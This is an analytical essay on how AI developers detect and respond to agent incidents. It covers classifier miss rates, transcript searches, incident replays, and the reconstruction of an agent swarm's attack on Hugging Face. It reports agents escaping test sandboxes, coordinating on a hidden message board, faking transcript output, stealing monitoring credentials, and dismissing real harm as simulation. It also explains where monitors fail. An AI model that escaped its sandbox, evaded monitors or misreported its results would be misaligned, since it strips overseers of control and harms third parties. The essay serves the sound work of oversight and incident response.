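Auto mode is the best-documented control of this kind for AI agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode combines fixed rules with a classifier. The rules let through actions that can do little damage, such as reading a file. The classifier allows or blocks the others based on what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

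The classifier works in two stages. A quick check flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, and a slower check re-examines the flagged ones. The second stage reduces the share of ordinary actions that auto mode wrongly blocks to 0.4%, measured on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. But it also raises the miss rate for dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 that Claude had attempted in real sessions.

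With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also leave out any actions that nobody noticed, because they include only those that an employee refused or that were flagged afterwards. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

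People did much worse in a later experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study, and replaced one of their approval requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic, the testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that asking a person to approve every step is a safe default.

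Another result, from an independent test, is weaker evidence about the classifier. None of 720 attempts to hijack an agent with hidden instructions succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. But the average success rate against these models was only 0.09% when they ran without extra safeguards. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, even without auto mode.

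On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced a different classifier for its tests of new models. It looks for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before the July incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

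Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would have flagged the July incidents, according to Kelly's *Anthropic Audited 141,006 Eval Runs*, a blog post from a company that sells agent monitoring. This is a sensible minimum requirement. But Anthropic built the classifier in response to those incidents, so this test can't show how well the classifier would handle a new kind of failure.

False alarms do much more harm when they end the task. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can usually find another way. A person is brought in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless run of 300 actions would include about 1.2 wrong blocks on average. If every block ended the run, about 70% of such runs would end early. A classifier that ends tasks therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate or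 a narrower target. Unexpected internet access is a good target because, in a sealed test, it means something is wrong even if the agent isn't at fault.

Anthropic also uses a modified version of this classifier during reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A model might learn that it earns more reward by evading the classifier, and then keep misbehaving in ways the classifier can't detect. Anthropic says it changed the classifier to avoid encouraging this. When it announced the change, most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed an updated version or a manual review.

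## Searching past records and estimating what was missed

Someone has to search old records to find out what Anthropic's models did in January, because the classifier the company announced in August can't show that. They then have to estimate how many failures the search missed.

Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, including everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests the models' most dangerous abilities. The search also covered practice runs from training and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A quick first stage scanned all the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. According to Anthropic, the search found the same four incidents again, comprising seven runs, and no other case of similar or worse severity.

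Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it searched 481 million transcripts, so the search added evidence that there weren't more. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the impression that the company needed the search to find them. The article is more convincing when it notes that almost no other developer could search on this scale. It also notes that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, which means a company that never searches may have nothing to report.

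The first stage made the search practical, but Claude never saw the transcripts that stage rejected. An agent that used a stolen password to open its own company's payroll system might never have contacted a public address, and a wrong calculation wouldn't involve one. The search therefore provides very little evidence about either kind of failure.

The result also depends on what counts as severe. Anthropic published it on 9 September, and 19 days later recognised that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the police a false tip in July. Anthropic considers such cases much less severe than the break-ins, so the false tip doesn't contradict the result. But it might have surprised someone who had read only that the search found nothing new.

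### Seven runs among 9.2 million

Even a very accurate reviewer would raise far more false alarms than real ones in a search like this. Suppose Claude recognised all seven bad runs and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones. (This rate and those in the table are assumptions, not measurements of Anthropic's search.) Claude would raise about 9,200 false alarms, and only one alarm in about 1,300 would be real. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 38 working weeks to check them all.

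| Assumed false-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92,000 | 0.008% |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 0.08% |
| 0.01% | 920 | 0.8% |
| 0.001% | 92 | 7% |
| 0.0001% | 9 | 43% |
| 0.000076% | 7 | 50% |

For half the alarms to be real, the reviewer can raise at most seven false ones, or one for every 1.3 million or so harmless transcripts it reads. A reviewer with auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4% would raise about 37,000. Without the first stage, the limit would be one false alarm per 69 million harmless transcripts.

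The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson described this problem in a 1999 paper on intrusion detection. In his example, a system produces a million audit records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches all 20 can wrongly flag only one record in 100,000. Anthropic's seven runs were about 26 times rarer among the transcripts Claude reviewed than the intrusions were among Axelsson's records.

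A second check on the flagged transcripts can remove most false alarms, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts and their errors are independent, only about nine of the first check's 9,200 false alarms will remain. If the same model reads the same misleading text twice, most of them may remain. The second check can also discard real failures. If two checks each catch 90% of failures and their errors are independent, both will flag only 81% of failures.

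Reviewers can also rank the alarms by how serious they look and start at the top. Then the false-positive rate matters less than whether the real failures rank near the top. Many false alarms will have the same cause, such as a harmless web address that appears in every run of one evaluation. A reviewer who understands that cause can dismiss thousands of alarms at once, but could also dismiss a real failure in the same evaluation.

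Searching where failures are more likely also reduces false alarms. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their secret message board. A task from this group was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task outside it. Anthropic's January incident also began when a task became impossible. An investigator with little time could reasonably start with runs in which the agent had no legitimate way to succeed.

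### Replaying known incidents

Checking a monitor's alarms reveals which ones are false but not which failures it missed, so measuring recall requires cases where the right answer is already known. Past incidents are the easiest to obtain, and a company can run the monitor over their transcripts.

Anthropic did this with the three incidents it had disclosed in July. It tested an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event and consists of Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a filter. It also tested the auto-mode classifier, which doesn't see the agent's explanations. The table gives the share of actions each one flagged or would have blocked.

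| Incident | Offline monitor | Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package | About 1% | About 50% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | About 50% during the attack | Not reported | 55% |
| Internal research model breaks into a web application | Flagged the incident | Nothing | 7% |

Anthropic concluded that the offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and on that basis the monitor treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the same actions.

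By contrast, the monitor flagged nothing in the internal research model's transcript once the reasoning was removed. It had caught that incident only because the model eventually identified the harm in its reasoning, and the actions alone looked like an ordinary hacking exercise. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents but would also have raised more false alarms.

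A further experiment shows how the order of evidence can mislead. Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly described only about 1% of them that way during the incident. A reviewer that reads a transcript in order, with the model's commentary, may be misled in the same way. Showing it short pieces out of order might help, but would make a harmful plan spread over many steps harder to recognise.

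The number of flagged actions needed to flag a whole run also matters. Mythos 5's run had nearly 1,900 actions, so flagging 1% of them gives about 19 warnings. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, a harmless run of that length has about an 85% chance of containing at least one flag, so flagging every run with a single warning would flag most long runs. Anyone comparing two monitors needs to know whether their recall refers to actions or to runs.

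High recall can also be useless if the detector flags too much harmless activity. The cyber classifiers that ship with Anthropic's released models would have stopped all three incidents almost immediately, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would presumably have stopped the harmless exercises for the same reason. Anthropic doesn't use them in these evaluations because they flag too much.

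In preliminary experiments, OpenAI replayed runs from the Hugging Face incident through its Auto-Review system, which would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging, but "most" is vague, and a persistent agent may respond to a block by trying another action. In Anthropic's limited tests, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after auto mode had blocked the first.

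OpenAI also searched the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found that both cheating and the sharing of unauthorised data between agents had increased over the training runs behind the incident. OpenAI says that hindsight improved the search's recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. That is a good reason to search again after every incident, but testing the improved search on the incident itself will overstate how well it finds unfamiliar behaviour.

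Replays also rely on incidents that somebody managed to find, which are probably easier to detect than the rest. There are also very few known incidents. Even if Anthropic's four incidents were a random sample of all its serious failures, a search that finds all four could have a true recall as low as 47%, since a search with that recall would still find all four about 5% of the time. Counting the seven runs separately would raise this lower bound, but four of them were near-copies that attacked the same company, so they are not independent tests.

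### Planting test cases

A company can get a larger sample by planting transcripts of invented failures in its archive and counting how many the search finds. If the search finds all 59 of 59 planted cases, the company can be 95% confident that the search's recall for such cases is at least 95%. To show with the same confidence that recall is at least 99%, the search must find all 299 of 299 planted cases.

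Suppose a company plants 60 cases. The first stage passes 54 of them to the reviewer, which flags 45. Overall recall is 75%, and both stages need work, since the first lost six cases and the second lost nine. If the search also finds four real failures, the best estimate of the true number is 4 / 0.75, or about 5.3, so the search has probably missed one or two.

Using planted failures to estimate what a search missed assumes that they are as hard to find as real ones. That would not have been true in the power-monitoring experiment. Planted cases should therefore differ in length, target and method. Some should include a calm and plausible explanation from the agent, and some should contain no web address.

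Anthropic already has material that could serve as planted cases. It ran Mythos 5 through 150 simulated versions of a flawed hacking exercise, and the model did something severely harmful in about 123 of them (82%). In all of the harmful runs, the model believed the situation was fake in some way. The transcripts are therefore a good test of whether the people running a search accept a model's claim that its situation is fake, but a poor test of anything else. Those people shouldn't know which cases are planted, and someone outside the team should hold a sealed list of them. Otherwise the company might report a break-in that never happened.

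Like other spot checks, reading a random sample of the rejected transcripts can miss rare failures. Anthropic's first stage rejected about 472 million transcripts. If people read 3,000 of those and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was bad, but there could still be up to about 470,000 bad transcripts.

### Estimating the total from two searches

Ecologists have a way to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, called capture-recapture. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a pond, tag them and put them back. Later they catch 80, of which 20 have tags. Tagged fish make up a quarter of the second catch, so the 100 tagged fish are probably about a quarter of the pond, which would then hold 400. If n₁ is the size of the first catch, n₂ the size of the second and m the number in both:

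estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Anthropic's first search found three incidents and the wide search found four, including those three. The formula gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean no incidents remain undiscovered. The usual formula for the margin of error gives zero, which is a warning sign. Whenever the second search finds everything the first found, the estimate equals the second search's count.

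The method also requires the two searches to be independent, and these weren't. Anthropic knew about all four incidents when it designed the wide search. Both searches looked for internet access, and both relied on AI to read transcripts, so a failure that one couldn't detect would probably have escaped the other too. In addition, the first search couldn't have found the January incident, because it didn't include that transcript. Counting only the transcripts that both searches covered gives an estimate of 3 × 3 / 3 = 3 incidents.

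The estimate can be much too low even when both searches cover the same records. Suppose there are ten failures. Five are obvious, and each search has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The other five are subtle, with a 10% chance each. On average, each search finds five failures and about 4.1 turn up in both, so the estimate is 5 × 5 / 4.1, or about 6.1. Together, the searches find about 5.9 different failures, so they appear to have missed almost none when they have actually missed about four.

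When two searches tend to find the same things, the estimate comes out too low, so it is best treated as a minimum. It would be more reliable if the searches used different evidence. One team could read transcripts while another worked only from network records, with neither seeing the other's results until both had finished. METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents partly meets this standard, because METR also has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. But METR already knows about the four incidents, so finding them again would be weak evidence of its recall.

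### Working out what many agents did

Each of Anthropic's runs involved one copy of a model, so a reviewer could follow what happened in a single transcript. But in the attack on Hugging Face, one agent might find a password, a second might use it, and a third might save the results. Investigators tried to reconstruct the attack from both ends.

At first, Hugging Face could see the attack only from the victim's side. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. They started with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model they could run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company. When Hugging Face published the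 disclosure, it still didn't know which model had attacked it.

Its later timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, sorted into about 6,280 groups. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes its description of the method in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Investigators recovered the actions from logs on an outside machine that the attackers had used as a base, then matched them with Hugging Face's records. The attackers had split up and encrypted much of what they sent, and the investigators deciphered most of it with help from GLM-5.2.

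Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Every destructive command to the cloud service used a setting that only simulates the result. Counting dangerous-looking commands would therefore have greatly exaggerated the damage. But failed attempts take time to read. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) highlights Hugging Face's remark that AI attackers increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

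Hugging Face could report only the actions it recovered. The blogger Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying of data in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data left. It was also hard to tell from the logs who was attacking. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", but investigators inside OpenAI later counted about 700 agents.

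OpenAI and Hugging Face compared details and realised they were investigating the same attack. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's software store.

The most detailed reconstruction is by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-pieces long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They reconstructed the attack in several steps:

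1. They sorted the board's entries. Most were fragments of files, which they joined into 5,855 files, and they could decode 4,489 of these. About 63,000 entries were ordinary messages.
2. They worked out when each action happened, because the transcripts recorded only roughly when a run began and ended. They used moments when an agent happened to see the time, such as on a web page. If an agent saw 12:00 at step 100 and 12:10 at step 150, step 120 probably happened at about 12:04.
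3. They matched messages on the board with the agents that wrote and read them.
4. They had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people, and rate each example from 1 to 5. Analysis agents then read the highest-rated examples and a random selection of the others.

The estimated times were good enough to put most events in order. The investigators hid about 139,000 known times and predicted each from its neighbours. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test is a weaker check on estimates in the long gaps between clusters.

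The investigators also measured how complete their evidence was, which few investigations do. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for where an agent had written each one. They traced 93 to the exact action and six only to an agent, and could not trace one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. They estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity, because some ended early or had lost steps when a machine reset. This check works because the message board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events.

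OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators asked for more, and OpenAI selected a larger set with a simple search for any run that had used the message board.

With the larger set, the researchers found that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead. An earlier search for deception had missed this tampering, so the researchers added a search aimed at it and found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests. They couldn't rule out having missed others, since a skilful fake would be harder to spot.

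This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors received. Perhaps OpenAI meant that nobody had altered the logs after they were recorded. A log can accurately record a false result if the agent has interfered with the program that produces the result.

Mythos 5's actions were better evidence than its reasoning, but the faked results show that this doesn't always hold. Here the agents discussed their tampering openly in their reasoning, while the recorded actions were sometimes false. An investigator can't decide in advance which part of a transcript to trust, but outside records help in both cases.

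Wijk and colleagues acknowledge relying heavily on AI. Their analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have read that much in six days.

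OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis. That is roughly $300 per transcript, though the total also covers the work on the message board. Studying 9.2 million transcripts at that price would cost nearly $3 billion. Anthropic's transcripts were probably much shorter on average, but the comparison shows why a broad search can't examine each run this closely.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think something outside the agents probably shut them down. Because the agents stopped, nobody knows whether their plan to cheat would have worked. The investigators also couldn't run the research model behind most of the activity to see how it would behave under other conditions.

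The scope OpenAI had agreed to did not cover other questions, such as how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, although agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that investigating all of these questions could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower investigation.

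## Acting on an alert and warning others

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Security monitoring later produced two correct alerts, and people investigated both. The break-in still happened because staff let one test continue and restarted others before they understood what the agents were doing.

### What OpenAI saw and did

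The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report. The table shows the number of days from each signal to 11 July, when agents first got secret data out of Hugging Face's systems, and to 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents.

| Signal | What OpenAI did | Days to the break-in | Days to the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
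| About 26 May: a team sees an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The news did not reach the leaders of the July response | 46 | 55 |
| 27 June: security alert | Investigated, but let the test continue | 14 | 23 |
| 5 July: alert after an outage | Shut down and rebuilt the software store, then resumed tests on 7 July | 6 | 15 |
| 16 July: Hugging Face announces the attack | Asked on 17 July whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Already over | 4 |
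| 19 July: security alert | Began stopping tests the same day | Already over | 1 |

The alert on 27 June was accurate. Responders traced unusual network activity to a hacking evaluation and found that its agents were using the company's software store to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI hasn't explained the staff's reasoning, but agents in a hacking evaluation are supposed to hack, so the activity may have looked roughly normal.

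Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the store. Responders discovered an unauthorised permanent account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed, which presumably reassured the responders. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC agents reached the internet again by a different route.

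The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after running their first command on one of Hugging Face's machines. They continued until 13 July.

The last alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, while agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A slow response can therefore let agents compromise a company's monitoring as well as its data.

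27 June was a Saturday, and 5 and 19 July were Sundays. The last alert came at about five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Nothing published shows that weekend staffing affected the company's decisions. But the attack on Hugging Face also ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

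### Why the signals did not add up

Each time, the responders dealt with the immediate problem. In June they explained some odd network traffic, and in July they repaired a broken service. Two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board by the end of June. But the leaders of the July response did not know about it, or did not understand what communication between the agents meant, so they treated the outage as an ordinary security fault.

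An invented example shows how much judging signs separately can matter. Suppose agents have seriously broken out in 1% of tests, and each of three signs is five times as likely to appear in those tests as in the others. After one sign, the chance of a serious breakout is about 5%. After two it is 20%, and after three it is 56%. Three people who each see one sign will each estimate a 5% risk, and each may reasonably let the test continue. (The calculation assumes that the signs are independent. OpenAI's probably weren't, since all three involved the same software store, so together they would have raised the risk by less.)

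An easy remedy is to attach the past 90 days of alerts about a system to every new alert about it. The file that responders opened on 5 July would then have included the June finding about the message board. It would have included the May observation only if the team that made it had reported it in a searchable form.

Hugging Face's software uses a language model to sort security records, and the correlation between several of those records exposed the break-in.

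Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes OpenAI as missing several warnings and failing to act on them. That seems fair, and OpenAI concedes that it should have responded earlier to some of the signals. But the important alerts are easy to pick out in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published how many other alerts its staff investigated and rightly dismissed in the same weeks, so outsiders can't tell how unusual the June alert looked at the time.

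OpenAI says that the monitors it now runs on agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But its staff had already received an accurate alert two weeks before. Another alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the test in response.

### How two investigations became one

OpenAI was already in contact with Hugging Face on 17 July, but as an ordinary customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI.) The link emerged only on 20 July, when OpenAI reported the stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

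This match alone did not prove that the companies were investigating the same attack. Two unrelated attackers can find the same leaked password, and OpenAI's agents had started with credentials that anyone could find online. The network name of OpenAI's software store, which Hugging Face had also found, was better evidence because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use it.

Companies can compare stolen credentials without revealing them if each shares only a SHA-256 fingerprint of every credential it has found. This is safe for long random credentials but not for short passwords. Fingerprints would have saved little time in this case, because OpenAI found the credentials only after its own alert on 19 July. If Hugging Face already had the network name on 17 July, asking OpenAI about it could have revealed the connection three days earlier.

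### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

OpenAI is now writing down which signs require action. Its planned triggers include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting around another company's security controls. In May, the team had seen examples of the first two, so these triggers would have applied 46 days before the break-in.

Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts are also expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had decided that it needed to stop. The people on call can now end an experiment themselves, and OpenAI is working on software that will end an evaluation if they don't respond.

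A 30-minute rule would have led to a pause by 12:33 on 19 July, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the alert was for unusual credential use, and staff only later linked it to the hacking evaluation. Responders can't pause a run until they know which one is responsible. OpenAI is therefore developing a tool that can halt every run of a given model, task or type at once.

Responders who know what to stop still have to find all of it. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that everything running the affected family of research models was shut down. But on 29 July, ten days after the first shutdowns, it found and stopped another version.

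Restarting a system should be harder than stopping it. In practices published on 16 October, NIST and two other US agencies recommend that operators resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA. The National Law Review adds that operators should first verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. On 7 July, a replay might well have given false reassurance, because OpenAI had blocked the old route and the agents then found another. A better test would also have let new agents act freely in an isolated copy of the rebuilt system.

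### The cost of stopping and the cost of waiting

If a failure doubles every D minutes, a response that takes R minutes lets it grow by a factor of 2^(R/D). At a doubling time of 50 minutes, as in Palisade's test of self-copying agents, a delay of five hours and 34 minutes would allow about hundredfold growth, while a 30-minute delay would allow growth by a factor of 1.5.

Suppose that if an alert is real, 10 systems are already affected and the number doubles every hour. Cleaning each one costs $2,000. Staff need six hours to find out whether the alert is real, and pausing the work for that time costs $30,000 in idle computers and wages.

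If staff let the work continue and the alert is real, 640 systems will be affected after six hours. The extra 630 will cost $1.26 million. If the alert is false, letting the work continue saves $30,000. With p as the chance that the alert is real, pausing is the cheaper choice when:

p × $1,260,000 > (1 − p) × $30,000

Pausing costs less on average than waiting whenever p, the chance that an alert is real, is above about 2.3%, or one real alert in 43. If a quarter of a detector's alerts are real, waiting would cost an average of $315,000 per alert, while pausing would waste an average of $22,500.

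Checking an alert for half an hour before pausing can still be worthwhile. If the alert is real, about four more systems would be affected in that time, at a cost of about $8,300. If the check clears nine out of ten false alarms, it saves an average of $27,000 per false alarm. Checking first is then cheaper unless the alert is more than about 77% likely to be real. But if the number of affected systems doubles every five minutes, the same half hour costs $1.26 million, and pausing at once is cheaper if the alert is more than about 2% likely to be real. A fixed 30-minute rule would therefore be much too slow for failures that spread this quickly.

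The calculation leaves out harm that money can't repair, and including it would favour pausing. It also treats each alert as a separate event. If a detector raised four evenly spaced false alarms a day and each caused a six-hour pause, work would stop permanently, and staff would soon find a way around the rule. That is a good reason to reserve automatic pauses for severe and fairly precise alerts.

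Organisations can also stop only part of a system. Saul advises them to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking production, and what would happen if they did nothing. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than it needs to. Isolating one machine may not be enough to contain an agent, because the agent can act through other connected services. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop therefore discussed containment based on an agent's permissions, which works only if each agent has its own credential.

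### Whom to warn

The ten voluntary practices from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA run from preparation to reporting. The agencies ask operators to do the following when an agent causes an incident:

- Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target.
- Share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders.
- Make any report the law requires, including reports to CISA.
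- Voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA what the agent did without permission, and why.
- Tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The first item would have applied to other services besides Hugging Face. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. One of these served as a relay and another as storage.

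The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. People can learn from near-misses before anyone is harmed. A workshop presentation, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes continuous information sharing among developers, researchers and governments from a formal report to an authority. A company might share a warning it only partly understands with its peers long before it could complete an official form.

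The practices give much less guidance on what victims should do. The security executive writing in TechRadar counts roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorised agent actions by four AI companies between July and October, about half of which involved actions that reached an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or testing such an agent at the time, so they were not the practices' main audience. According to the same article, OpenAI notified Australia of the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened, so the notification would have been on 10 September. OpenAI had recognised the incident in August, so it took between 10 and 40 days to notify Australia after that.

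### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Mondaq, *California Enacts SB-53*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets fixed deadlines for these reports.

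| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York | A list that closely follows California's | 72 hours |
| EU | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most others |
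| October practices | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls; near-misses | None |

These deadlines start only once the developer knows about the incident. Counted from 20 July, a 72-hour deadline would have given OpenAI until 23 July, and the EU code's five-day deadline until 25 July. If a five-day deadline had run from the June alert, a report would have been due on 2 July, nine days before the break-in. A regulator might not have reacted in that time, but preparing the report could have alerted someone senior to the message board.

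### Would a silent failure count?

Most of California's definition depends on death, injury or catastrophe. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The attack on Hugging Face caused nothing like this. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies.

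The EU's definition is broader. The attack would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, though it is less clear how the rules treat an internal research model that was never for sale. EU data protection law also covers many silent failures that involve personal data. An organisation must normally tell the authorities within 72 hours after learning of a security breach that exposed or altered such data, even if nobody was physically hurt.

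The October definition fits an agent's silent misbehaviour much better. It doesn't require damage, so it could cover an agent that used a found password to open the payroll system. Technology Policy Institute (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions don't suit an authorised agent that causes harm. But the October definition excludes actions prompted by an attacker's hidden instructions, even though the victim's records might look identical in both cases.

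None of these rules clearly covers a wrong result that nobody notices. In the earlier example of a faulty update to an invoice-checking program, no agent exceeded its instructions, nobody was injured, and each customer lost a little money. NIST has proposed a broader category for harm from an AI system's use or failure, which could include such a case, but someone would still have to recognise the harm before reporting it. A definition could instead include any fault that may have changed more than a set number of results, even if nobody has shown that it caused a loss.

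Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring of agents for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not the invoices.

California's attorney general has meanwhile used older laws to sue OpenAI. On 16 November, he accused the company of creating a public nuisance, breaking the state's unfair competition law, and ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

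### Reasons to wait before disclosing

A public warning can expose victims or reveal an unrepaired weakness to attackers. OpenAI avoided some of this risk in July by privately reporting the software store's flaw to its manufacturer the day after responders found the compromise. Its technical report also withholds the name of one affected service, calling it "Organization 1". A company can first warn the people who need to act, then publish the details after they have replaced their passwords and installed repairs. This justifies delaying publication only until the repairs are finished, and it doesn't justify delaying the warning to victims.

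Early reports can also be wrong. On 16 July, Hugging Face supposed that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an openly available one. The attack actually came from a developer's own test. OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July, described one of the models as "pre-release", but a week later the company clarified that it had never intended to release that model.

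The warnings were still useful despite both mistakes. Hugging Face told its users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts, which was good advice whoever the attacker was. In an early warning, a company can separate what it has confirmed from what it suspects, and say when the next update will come.

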